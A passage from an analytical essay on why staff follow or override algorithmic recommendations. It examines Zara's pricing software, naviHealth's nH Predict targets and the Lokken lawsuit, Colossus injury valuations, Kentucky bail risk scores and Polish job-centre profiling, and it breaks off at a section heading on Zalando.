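If stock worth €100,000 at regular prices brings in €50,000, Y is 50, which is roughly Zara's historical average. The value of the initial stock is fixed once the sale begins, so the prices that maximise revenue also maximise Y. But a manager who saw a Y of 31 in the fourth week could not easily tell whether that was good.

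A year later, Zara added a comparison with the previous year's sale. Next to the current Y, the manager now saw her Y for the same group in the same week of that sale, and its final value. If last year's figure for the fourth week was 28, she could see that she was ahead.

Showing Y alone had no detectable effect on average adherence. After Zara added last year's figure, adherence among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores, and the two groups ended at similar levels. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also divided managers into quarters by their earlier adherence. The table gives the estimated percentage-point changes for franchise managers in each quarter.

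| Earlier adherence | After Zara displayed Y | After Zara added last year's Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest quarter | +5.3 (could be chance) | +15.3 |
| Second quarter | −1.5 (could be chance) | +5.5 |
| Third quarter | +1.0 (could be chance) | +0.1 (could be chance) |
| Highest quarter | −16.1 | −4.7 |

The 15.3-point rise among managers who had overridden most is probably larger than the feedback's effect on them. Managers with unusually low or high adherence in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next, whatever the screen shows. The regression doesn't remove this effect, because it compares each quarter of franchise managers with all managers of Zara's own stores. The large fall in the highest quarter after Zara first displayed Y seems to be the same effect. But a drift towards the average can't easily explain why adherence rose by 9.5 points across all franchise managers.

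That average is also uncertain because Zara made each change for everyone at once, so no group kept the old screen. Managers of Zara's own stores serve as the comparison, but they had helped to develop the software and, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, already took Y into account before it appeared on the screen. The 9.5 points understates the effect if these managers also responded to the changes, and overstates it if franchise managers were catching up anyway as they got used to the software. The researchers control for the number of sales in which each manager had used the software, but they still call these results preliminary.

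Revenue also improved, with Y higher overall in winter 2013 than in winter 2010. Zara had the exact figures disguised, however, and better collections or stronger demand could have contributed. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who made more frequent overrides earned less revenue. Slow sales could explain this even if overrides didn't reduce revenue, because they would lower revenue and, on the study's own estimates, lead managers to override more. The trial in Belgium and Ireland remains the best evidence that following the software raises revenue.

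### Learning from the figures or responding to measurement

Managers may have followed the software more because they learned that its prices were better, but the new figures were poor evidence of this. Last year's Y doesn't show what would have happened if a manager had accepted a price she rejected. If her Y rises from 28 to 31, the reason might be the software's advice, more popular skirts or the weather. She could compare groups where she followed the software with groups where she didn't, but she would have to do that herself.

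Even before Zara displayed Y, the software recalculated its revenue forecast whenever a manager changed a price. Managers could therefore see when a price cut was forecast to lose money, and they often made the cut anyway. Managers who didn't trust the software's forecasts had little reason to be persuaded by another.

The comparison seems more likely to have changed what managers were trying to achieve. A manager trying to beat last year's revenue has less reason to cut a price just to clear the shelves, so she will agree with the software more often even if her opinion of its forecasts hasn't changed. Saez de Tejada Cuenca reports that after Zara added last year's figure, managers became less likely to cut prices the software recommended keeping. This supports the explanation only weakly, because such cuts were a common kind of override and almost anything that raised adherence would probably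 have reduced them.

Managers may also have responded to being measured. Measurement alone probably wasn't enough, because average adherence barely moved when managers saw only Y. But a manager who sees a Y of 31 feels little pressure until she also sees that last year's was 35. The study doesn't establish whether superiors used this comparison to judge managers, so it can't show whether the comparison pressured managers or changed their goals. Zara could have tested this by showing the comparison privately to some managers and telling others that their superiors would also see it.

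### Feedback on results and a score for obedience

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that managers' incentive pay was proportional to the revenue they generated, but don't say whether franchise companies used the same formula as Zara. They describe no link between adherence and anyone's pay or evaluation, and they say that Zara deliberately let managers depart from the recommendations. The case therefore can't show the effect of a compliance metric, although Zara had the data to create one because it recorded every recommended and final price. They think a company in this position should help managers understand the software without imposing adherence or monitoring them.

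An override can raise a manager's revenue while lowering her adherence score. Suppose she would earn €50,000 from stock worth €100,000 at regular prices if she followed every recommendation. She expects a festival to fill the shops next week, so she overrides one price in ten and earns €52,000. Her Y rises from 50 to 52, but her adherence falls from 100% to 90%. If she had been wrong about the festival and earned €48,000, her Y would have fallen to 48 but her adherence would still have been 90%, so only Y shows whether her overrides helped.

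Revenue is a noisier measure, though. The effect of one good override may be too small to notice among hundreds of prices, and a warm winter can make every decision about coat prices look bad. A supervisor who punished managers for falling below last year's Y could also make them afraid to try anything unusual, even without an adherence target.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca treat higher adherence as an improvement because they consider the software's prices the best available in most cases. They accept that managers sometimes have private information, but they don't estimate how much individual overrides earned or lost. Some of the overrides that managers stopped making after the screen changed may have been good. If a manager had used the new figures to make better overrides without making fewer, the adherence rate would not have risen.

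## Insurance staff held to a figure set by software

naviHealth, an American company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital, uses software called nH Predict to estimate how many days a patient will spend in a nursing home. In 2023 it gave staff a target of keeping total days within 1% of those estimates, according to internal documents, former employees and a lawsuit that hasn't reached trial. That is closer to a true compliance metric than the Zara and RealPage cases. Zara had the data to judge managers on their adherence but apparently didn't use it that way, and the federal complaint against RealPage doesn't describe landlords scoring individual employees.

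Colossus, a program that values injury claims for motor insurers, is weaker evidence. Critics say insurers could adjust it to produce low payments, but this doesn't show that insurers judged staff by its figures.

### How the estimate reached the patient

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. About half of its members have private plans called Medicare Advantage, and many of these plans pay naviHealth to manage nursing-home stays. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

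Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the medical news outlet STAT, watched one naviHealth employee use nH Predict. The patient was a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The employee entered his conditions and answered questions such as whether he could eat with a spoon. nH Predict compared him with a database of 6 million earlier patients and estimated a stay of 17 days. After years of watching similar cases, the employee immediately doubted the estimate.

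The 17 days are a forecast of how long he will stay, not how long he should. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who researches algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that the length of past stays also depended on whether patients had family help and could afford to pay. The forecast becomes a recommendation only if managers expect staff to end payment on the predicted day.

naviHealth calls the employees who follow patients through their stays care coordinators. They are nurses and therapists, and about 1,500 of them review continuing stays. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a coordinator uses nH Predict to help choose the dates of these reviews. At each review she can approve more days or refer the patient to a medical director, a physician who decides whether to stop payment. She can't refuse payment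 herself.

On this account, a coordinator who doubts the 17 days can approve more. But former employees told Ross and Herman that they had to request extensions, that physicians refused most of these requests, and that managers wanted reviews timed so that patients could leave on the predicted date.

### A ceiling on total days

Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained set a target for 2022 of keeping stays within 3% of the estimates. One coordinator's performance goals for 2023 lowered this to "<1% overall", measured across her patients' combined days. If the software estimated 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. A presentation to a larger group of staff tracked monthly results against the 1% target. They met it early in the year but went over it in the summer.

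This differs from a target for how often an employee accepts recommendations. If five of the ten patients stay 15 days instead of the estimated ten, and the other five stay five days, the total is still 100, so the coordinator has hit the target exactly while departing from every estimate. The target discourages her from exceeding the total, but Ross and Herman's example includes no penalty for finishing well under it. It therefore works like a cap on total days, set by adding up the software's estimates.

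The targets leave little room. A coordinator with 50 patients and an average estimate of 17 days has a total of 850 days. The 3% target allows 25 extra days and the 1% target allows eight. One patient who needs ten extra days of intravenous antibiotics would put her over the 1% target unless another patient left early.

The change from 3% to 1% may exaggerate how much the target tightened, though. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which patients soon went back to hospital or chose to recover at home, but the 2022 document didn't mention them. If the earlier target left them out and two of the 50 patients leave after five days, the coordinator would have about 32 extra days for the other 48 under the 1% target, compared with 24 under the 3% target. Her score would also improve if a patient got worse and returned to hospital.

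A coordinator can also exceed the limit by chance. Suppose the estimates are right on average, individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days, and every patient stays exactly as long as he should. A coordinator with 50 patients a month would still exceed the 1% limit in about 44% of months and the 3% limit in about 33%. Over a year, with 600 patients, she would exceed the 1% limit about 30% of the time and the 3% limit about 6% of the time. To be safe, she would have to aim for shorter stays than the software predicted.

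A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and didn't apply to any individual patient's care. Luck would nearly cancel out over many thousands of patients, so a company-wide target would be much fairer than a personal one. But the 2023 document listed the target among a single coordinator's goals, and a former coordinator, Amber Lynch, said her managers held her to it personally.

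### What happened to staff who missed the target

Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly dismissed, for missing the target. Even in 2021, before the documented targets, managers questioned staff who tried to extend stays past the predicted date, and asked whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining.

Lynch is the only named employee whose dismissal Ross and Herman describe. naviHealth put her on a performance plan, gave her chances to improve and fired her in spring 2023. She said she was fired for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documentation late. She blamed her caseload for the late paperwork. Her account shows that the target could count against an employee, but not that missing it alone was enough to get someone fired.

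Not all staff distrusted the software. Several former employees found it helpful for understanding patients' needs and objected only to how managers used it. One supported its aim of getting people home sooner, because nursing homes carry a risk of infection. Others doubted particular estimates, and some said so. In 2021, coordinators in at least two states recorded that patients weren't ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics, but physicians overruled them and ended payment.

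Other doubts may never have reached a physician. The former coordinators told Ross and Herman that asking for extensions too often meant choosing between their performance and their conscience. Theirs is the clearest account of deference in either case, but it comes from a few people who had left the company or were unhappy with it. Two of the three former employees in the November 2023 article were anonymous.

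Coordinators who accepted the estimate could also be criticized. Patients who appealed usually gained several more days, and Lynch said her supervisor told her that she had too many appeals. The supervisor asked whether she had found out why patients were appealing, which Lynch took to mean that she should have explained the decision to them better. So $F$, the blame for a failed acceptance in the threshold rule, was above zero, but it gave her little reason to question an estimate because the criticism was about how she had handled the patient.

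Lynch could also pass on blame. When families shouted at her, she told them that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the final decision. This was true, but it left nobody plainly responsible for the 17 days, because the coordinator could point to the physician and the company could say that the physician had applied Medicare's rules.

### UnitedHealth's defence and the Lokken case

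UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to refuse care or giving staff an incentive to do so. It says medical directors make those decisions by applying Medicare's criteria to each patient. It repeated this in a 2026 memorandum, with sworn statements from two managers. Until May 2023, staff who referred a request for nursing-home admission to a medical director also ran an nH Predict report, but UnitedHealth says medical directors never relied on these reports to refuse admission.

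Ross and Herman found one case in which a medical director did cite the software. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a broken shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. A naviHealth physician mentioned that figure when asserting that she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Walter belonged to a different insurer's plan and UnitedHealth didn't yet own naviHealth, so the case is weak evidence of what UnitedHealth did later.

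The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023, in a case named after one of the patients, Gene Lokken. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the remaining question is whether software made them instead.

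In January 2026 the plaintiffs asked for documents about how naviHealth evaluated its staff. Their filing, *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026), alleges that the company evaluates coordinators directly on their adherence to nH Predict and disciplines or dismisses those who deviate. UnitedHealth replied that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't refuse care. It cited an earlier case in which a court had called the theory that employees misbehaved to improve their scores "too remote and speculative" to justify opening personnel files.

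UnitedHealth's argument does not account for the coordinator's power to approve care. She can approve five more days and the patient stays, but if she refers the patient to a medical director to protect her score, the insurer may stop paying. A target for coordinators could therefore increase refusals even if no medical director ever looked at nH Predict. The size of the increase would depend on how often the medical directors refused.

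The judge mostly sided with the plaintiffs in this dispute. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, she told UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. She refused to extend this to every naviHealth employee's disciplinary records. She treated the documents as relevant but did not decide whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to determine coverage.

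In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected patients. The plaintiffs want compensation for having overpaid for their insurance. By August the two sides were disputing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a "filed-rate" defence, under which, broadly, courts can't second-guess prices filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposes the addition and argues that UnitedHealth raised the defence too late.

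### Did the target change decisions?

According to a 2024 Senate report cited by the plaintiffs, UnitedHealth refused 8.7% of claims for care after hospital in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. This increase doesn't isolate the effect of the target. It came before the 1% target existed, and naviHealth took over these reviews for UnitedHealth in July 2019, so procedures, training and staff changed along with the software. UnitedHealth also notes that the Senate investigation covered several tools besides nH Predict.

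Another explanation is that naviHealth restricted its staff directly, which could raise refusals even if nobody worried about a performance score. Ross and Herman report that employees who screened requests for admission had to send whole categories of patients to a physician, including most permanent nursing-home residents. Staff said the physicians nearly always refused these requests. naviHealth disputed this and said that such cases were complex. It dropped the restrictions in November 2023, and an employee described suddenly being free to approve care.

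The documents that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce could help distinguish between these explanations. If coordinators were protecting their scores, those already over the limit late in a month should approve fewer extra days than colleagues who had similar patients but were still under it. A rule that applied to everyone wouldn't produce that difference.

### Colossus and the case for consistency

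After a car crash, the insurer of the driver at fault may owe the injured person money for pain and suffering. No market sets a price for this, so two claims adjusters, the employees who settle claims, can value the same injury very differently. Software called Colossus estimates an amount from details of the injury. In Computerwoche's *Consumer group*, Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation of America said that more than half of the 20 largest US motor and property insurers used it in 2012.

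The software's maker, Computer Sciences Corporation, first sold it as a way to save money and later as a way to make payments consistent. The Consumer Federation says the pitch changed because some insurers were uncomfortable with the talk of savings. Consistency is still a reasonable goal. If one adjuster would offer $8,000 for a neck injury and another $14,000, the claimant's payment depends on which adjuster handles the claim. Software that gives both adjusters a value of $11,000 removes that difference.

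But software can be consistent and wrong. Insurers can "tune" Colossus to change how it values injuries. If an insurer lowers the $11,000 to $9,000, similar claimants still receive similar amounts, but they all receive less. Mark Romano, who was the expert on Colossus at Allstate and its sister company Encompass for almost ten years, made this criticism in a 2012 report for the Consumer Federation. Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Says Auto Insurers 'Lowball' Injury Payments with Computerized Systems* (2012) quotes him saying that manipulated software could save insurers tens of millions of dollars. However, Romano was writing for a campaigning group, and his claim that insurers can lower payments this way doesn't establish how many did.

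State insurance regulators investigated Allstate's use of Colossus and reached an agreement with the company. The Consumer Federation of America (2012) called the investigation incomplete because it covered only one insurer, and said the agreement changed little about how Allstate adjusted the software. In 2014 the federation asked regulators to review Allstate's practices again.

These complaints are about how insurers set the software's values. They don't show that Allstate or any other insurer scored adjusters on staying close to those values, or tied their pay to doing so. Adherence still matters, because cutting a valuation from $11,000 to $9,000 saves nothing if adjusters keep paying $11,000. But adjusters could follow the lower figure because of a compliance metric, because they need approval to pay above a set limit, or because they trust the software.

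Adjusters may also influence the figure without overriding it. According to Insurance Journal, Colossus valuations depend on accurate data entry. An adjuster who records every symptom will therefore probably get a higher value than one who records only the main injury, even if both accept the figure Colossus produces. High adherence can hide a lot of judgement in the data that staff enter. The same could happen with nH Predict's questions about spoons and newspapers, though none of the former employees reported influencing the figure this way.

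The table shows how strong the evidence is for each step from the software's output to an employee's decision.

| Step | naviHealth | Colossus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the software's figure to a target | Documented. Internal documents set the limit, and the company acknowledges the 1% target | Alleged that insurers tuned values to reach the payments they wanted. This isn't a target for adjusters |
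| From the target to an employee's appraisal | Documented as one of several measures. Former staff allege discipline for missing it | Not established by the complaints about tuning |
| From the appraisal to a decision | Alleged by former staff. The rise in refusals allows only a weak inference | Inferred only that lower values reduce payments if adjusters follow them |

### How claims and care differ from prices

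Valuing a claim resembles setting a price. The adjuster chooses an amount, the claimant can refuse it, and the adjuster may have information the software lacks. According to Insurance Journal (2010), the Consumer Federation complained that Colossus didn't assess the credibility of witnesses. An adjuster who has met a convincing witness might therefore have good reason to offer more than the software suggests.

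As at the hotel, some mistakes are hard to see. A claimant may refuse an offer that is too low and sue, but if it is too high he accepts, and nobody learns that he would have taken less. When Colossus recommends $11,000 and an adjuster pays $14,000, however, a supervisor sees a recorded excess of $3,000, even if a jury would have awarded $20,000. Unlike hotel guests, claimants can't go to a rival, so an insurer that makes low offers has less to fear from competition.

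Approving care is less like pricing, because a patient who meets Medicare's criteria has a right to care regardless of what similar patients received. In 1987 a federal court ruled in *Fox v. Bowen* that nursing-home patients must get an individual assessment of their need for therapy. A hotel has no comparable duty to work out the right price for each guest.

The employer's interests differ too, so the naviHealth case doesn't show how long a pricing department would keep a target that cost it revenue. A hotel loses money when an employee accepts a price that is too low, which gives it a reason to change a metric that keeps staff from raising good objections. But when a coordinator accepts an estimate that is too short, the insurer usually saves money and the patient bears most of the harm. Appeals are a partial check on this. Ross and Herman report that in early 2023 appeals added tens of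 thousands of days to stays, and that naviHealth told coordinators to ask patients why they had appealed.

A hotel that copied naviHealth's target might require an employee's total revenue per booked room to stay no more than 1% below what the software's prices would have brought in. It wouldn't count overrides, so she could charge the wedding party €149 when the software recommended €118 without hurting her score. She would still have a reason to accept a recommended price she thought was too high, because any discount would count against her 1%.

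## Kentucky judges and Polish job-centre clerks: the cost of departing from a score

naviHealth's coordinators had a numerical target and managers who could discipline them for missing it. Judges in Kentucky faced much lighter pressure. When a 2011 law began recommending that they release most defendants without bail money, they could override it with a few words on the phone. Their decisions changed anyway, and court records show by how much. Job-centre clerks in Poland could also override a computer's score, but reportedly almost never did. Both cases offer field evidence about public officials, so they apply to pricing only by analogy.

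### A recommendation over the phone

After an arrest, a Kentucky judge decides whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies the scoring system used from March 2011 to June 2013, which predicted whether a released defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. A court officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions and added up the points. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

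For example, a defendant with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), an earlier misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. An earlier felony conviction would have added one point and made the same defendant high risk.

Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail, the officer phoned a judge and described the person and the alleged offence. The judge decided in a few minutes. Judges heard the risk level but not the points, and the officer could leave the level out until 8 June 2011, when House Bill 463 took effect and made it a required part of the call. The law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk.

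A judge who wanted money bail despite the recommendation had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer was enough. The fixed cost of an override, $c$ in the threshold rule, was therefore close to zero.

The law called for a large change. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. To match judges' existing practice, the state would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, not below 14. The cut-off was a policy choice, and the state could have set a much stricter one using the same risk scores.

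### Separating the recommendation from the risk level

Most software gives its users a prediction and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which one changes decisions. Kentucky judges received risk levels before they received recommendations. If a recommendation matters only because judges learn from it how risky a defendant is, the new law should not have changed the decisions of judges who already knew the risk level.

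Albright compares about 131,000 initial bail decisions from before and after the law. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, while the share for high-risk defendants did not rise similarly. The law, about 150 pages long, also required police to stop making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excludes those offences.

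The second comparison is between defendants just either side of the cut-offs. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but only the first got a recommendation for release. Judges already treated the two differently before the law took effect, because they fell into different risk levels and the second was more likely to have a felony conviction. The recommendation's effect is how much that difference in treatment grew afterwards.

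| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points), where the recommendation stops | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points), where it doesn't change | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points (could be chance) |

(The gaps are differences in the percentage of defendants whom judges released without money bail.)

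The lower cut-off helps with a remaining problem. Some officers hadn't mentioned risk levels before the law required it, so part of the 6.2 points could come from judges hearing the levels for the first time. Albright divides 7.9 by 9.9 and estimates that judges had used risk levels in about 80% of cases. If $L$ is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", the recommendation's own effect is

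$$R = 6.2 - 0.2L.$$

$L$ can be at most about 8.1, because 80% of it has to fit within the 6.5-percentage-point gap that existed before the law. The recommendation's effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Among defendants who scored 14, judges released 16% without money bail, so the recommendation raised lenient decisions near the cut-off by roughly 30–40%.

The 30–40% range allows for uncertainty about $L$ but treats the four measured gaps as exact. The two gaps from before the law rest on less than three months of data, so the true uncertainty must be wider than the range shows.

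In another check, which doesn't depend on the cut-offs, Albright looks at defendants facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk points. A judge would have known that these people were low risk without hearing a label, yet the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Together, these results are good evidence that a recommendation can change a decision without giving the decision-maker new information about the case.

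### Cover for a lenient mistake

Albright argues that the recommendation made a lenient mistake less damaging to the judge personally. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but if she sets bail that the defendant can't pay, nobody learns whether he would have behaved. A judge who cares about her reputation will therefore set money bail too often. Once the law recommends release, she can say she followed it, and the legislature takes part of the blame.

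In the threshold rule, for a judge whose own choice is money bail, $F$ is the blame if she accepts the recommendation and the defendant offends, and $O$ is the blame if she overrides it and jails someone harmless. Suppose that without any recommendation a lenient mistake would bring blame of 1 and a harsh one 0.1. She then sets money bail whenever she thinks the chance that the defendant will offend is above 0.1/1.1, or 9%. If the recommendation halves the blame for leniency, her threshold rises to 0.1/0.6, or 17%. She releases more people, but she still overrides the recommendation on a fairly small doubt.

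At the hotel, by contrast, people notice when the employee's own price turns out to be wrong, but not when the recommended price does. The recommendation and the visibility of errors therefore both encourage her to accept the software's price. In Kentucky, the recommendation encouraged release but the visibility of errors discouraged it, which may be why judges still set money bail for a little over half of the defendants whom the law recommended releasing.

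Albright supports the explanation with anecdotes from elsewhere. Judges in New York routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and a district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. These stories suggest that following a recommendation can protect an official and departing from one can make her easier to attack, which the mock-juror experiments also found.

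Albright's results don't show why Kentucky's judges changed their decisions. Albright tests the blame explanation against only one alternative, that recommendations matter purely as information about risk. Judges might also have released more people because they thought they should respect a new law, or because saying nothing was easier than giving even a short reason. McLaughlin and Spiess's model allows for another possibility, that people feel worse about their own mistakes than about mistakes they make by following a recommendation, even when nobody is watching.

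The results for the safest defendants fit these alternatives at least as well. A judge had little to fear from releasing someone with no record on a minor charge, so protection from blame shouldn't have mattered much. But decisions in these cases changed by about as many percentage points as decisions for defendants in general. This isn't decisive, because the size of the change also depends on how many decisions were close calls, and minor cases may have included more of those. Albright says only that the results are "consistent with" lower liability. An earlier abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* described the same mechanism as "reputational cover".

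*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* tests the effect of public scrutiny more directly, by studying judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often doesn't seem to have prevented much crime.

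That is some of the best field evidence that officials follow a score more closely when a mistake would hurt them more. But detention is also the safer choice for a judge whose voters fear crime, so she might have become harsher before the election even without a score. Recommendations to release could separate the two motives, since a judge who wants protection from blame should follow those more often too, while a judge who only wants to look tough should follow them less.

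Two other studies that Albright cites find that recommendations affect decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied arithmetic mistakes in American sentencing guidelines that made some defendants' recommended sentences too high or too low, and found that judges' sentences moved in the same direction as the mistakes. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, but the software's risk predictions changed at the same time. Neither study shows whether officials believed the recommendations or merely deferred to them.

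A score probably gives a judge little protection from blame if her voters consider it unfair. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) notes that scores seem to make judges' decisions more legitimate because they follow a mechanical procedure, but that some scholars think scores reduce legitimacy by entrenching inequality.

### What happened after the first months

In an earlier study of the same law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist and law professor Megan Stevenson found less impressive results. She found that the law changed how judges set bail but led to only a small increase in releases, and that both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also rose. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac concluded that such reforms in Kentucky and Virginia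 had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

These findings mostly don't conflict with Albright's. The Intercept (2020) puts the initial rise in releases without bail money at 13 percentage points. Albright's 15-point rise applies to the 90% of defendants who got the recommendation, which works out at 13.5 points across all defendants.

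The studies' findings differ because they measure different outcomes. Albright measures whether the judge's first decision required bail money. A defendant who has to pay may still get out, and if he hasn't paid within 24 hours, Kentucky's officers tell the court, which can change the terms. Suppose judges waive bail money for 15 more defendants in every hundred, but ten of them would have paid and been released anyway. The recommendation has then changed 15 decisions, but only five more people leave jail.

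The fading effect is harder to explain by blame avoidance, because judges had no obvious reason to stop using the law's protection if it lasted. Perhaps they complied at first because the law was new and stopped when nobody objected to overrides. Or they may have found the protection weaker than they had hoped, because a newspaper reporting a released defendant's crime would still print the judge's name. Albright cites evidence that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Kentucky also replaced the risk tool in July 2013, so changes after that date may have had other causes.

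Albright's data end in June 2013, and her estimates average the two years after the law. They show that the recommendation had an effect over that period but provide little evidence of how long the effect would have lasted. This is a reason for a company not to judge new software by how closely staff follow it in the first few months.

The overrides weren't necessarily good judgement. Albright (2019), cited in *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. A judge on the phone may know something that the 12 questions don't cover, but the freedom to act on it also allows for prejudice.

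### Poland's three profiles

In May 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a score that sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance* explains that the profile determined what support a job centre could offer, such as training, an apprenticeship or help finding vacancies. The score used personal details such as where people lived and whether they had a disability.

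A clerk gathered some of the data in a computer-based interview. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to choose from fixed answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, the algorithm put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut large numbers of people out of employment programmes and left them no right of appeal.

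Polish job-centre clerks could change the profile, but the usually quoted figure is that they did so in only about 0.6% of cases. The reasons usually given are lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Neither the figure nor the reasons are confirmed, so they deserve much less weight than Kentucky's court records.

The reported reasons match three of the motives that could make a hotel employee accept €118: effort, blame and belief. A low override rate may understate how much judgement clerks used, because a clerk who chooses among 22 obstacles can influence the profile before the computer calculates it. An insurance adjuster can influence a Colossus valuation in the same way, through the symptoms she records.

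Even so, the rules suggest why clerks might seldom have objected. Unemployed people couldn't appeal, and HIIG reports that those applying for help didn't know how the profiling worked. A clerk who accepted a wrong profile was therefore unlikely to hear about it. Suppose she expected blame of only 0.1 for either kind of mistake, but gave the time and awkward questions involved in changing a profile a weight of 0.2. She would change a profile only if her confidence that it was wrong exceeded 0.3/0.2, or 150%. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, this small inconvenience would stop her from ever changing a profile, even though she had little blame to fear.

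The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It called for a right of appeal and a firmer legal basis than internal regulations. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to set out the data used for profiling. It didn't rule on whether clerks checked the scores properly. The profiling system ended in 2019 (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, 2020, *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*).

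### Rare scandals and small losses

| | Kentucky judge | Polish clerk | Hotel employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work needed to override | A few words on a call | Changing the profile, reportedly with little time to consider it | A figure, a reason from a list and a sentence |
| If accepting was a mistake | A released defendant offends, perhaps in the news | Someone misses out on help and can't appeal | The hotel is full at too low a price |
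| If overriding was a mistake | A harmless person stays in jail, unnoticed | Someone gets unsuitable help, with the clerk's change on file | Empty rooms appear next to her name |
| How often they override | A little over half of lenient recommendations | About 0.6%, unconfirmed | Invented case |

A judge's worst mistake can end her career. If she releases 1,000 people and one of them kills someone, her record is excellent on average, but voters may remember only that case. She therefore has reason to focus on the worst possible outcome, and she may highly value a recommendation that protects her from even some of the blame.

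Pricing mistakes rarely draw public attention the way a judge's mistakes can. If an employee accepts 119 bad recommendations that each cost €31, the hotel loses €3,689, but no single price stands out and the press doesn't cover the loss. Pricing staff should therefore have less to fear from any one mistake than judges do, so the 30–40% effect in Kentucky can't be used to estimate the effect in a pricing department.

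The clerk is closer to pricing staff in that she handled many routine cases, answered to a supervisor and was unlikely to appear in the news. If her case is a guide, the effort of departing from a score and everyday pressure from managers may matter more in pricing than fear of a disaster. But as with naviHealth's patients, someone outside the organisation bore most of the loss.

A recommendation can change a decision even when it gives the employee no new information, and even when an override takes only a few words. This is the part of the mechanism that carries over best to hotel pricing. Which way fear of blame shifts her decision then depends on which mistakes other people can see. A judge can't control that, because a new arrest after release is public and a needless detention isn't. But a hotel can choose whether its monthly report lists only the employee's overrides or also the nights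 that sold out too cheaply.

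## What human price changes are worth, and what is lost when they stop

A company that encourages its staff to object gains only if their prices earn more than the ones they replace. Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, tested this by blocking some of its managers' price changes at random. Some of the blocked changes would have lost money, while others would have earned a good deal. In a study of nine hotels, managers seem to have had a lot of information that the software lacked, but to have used very little of it when setting prices.

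### How Zalando blocked price changes at random

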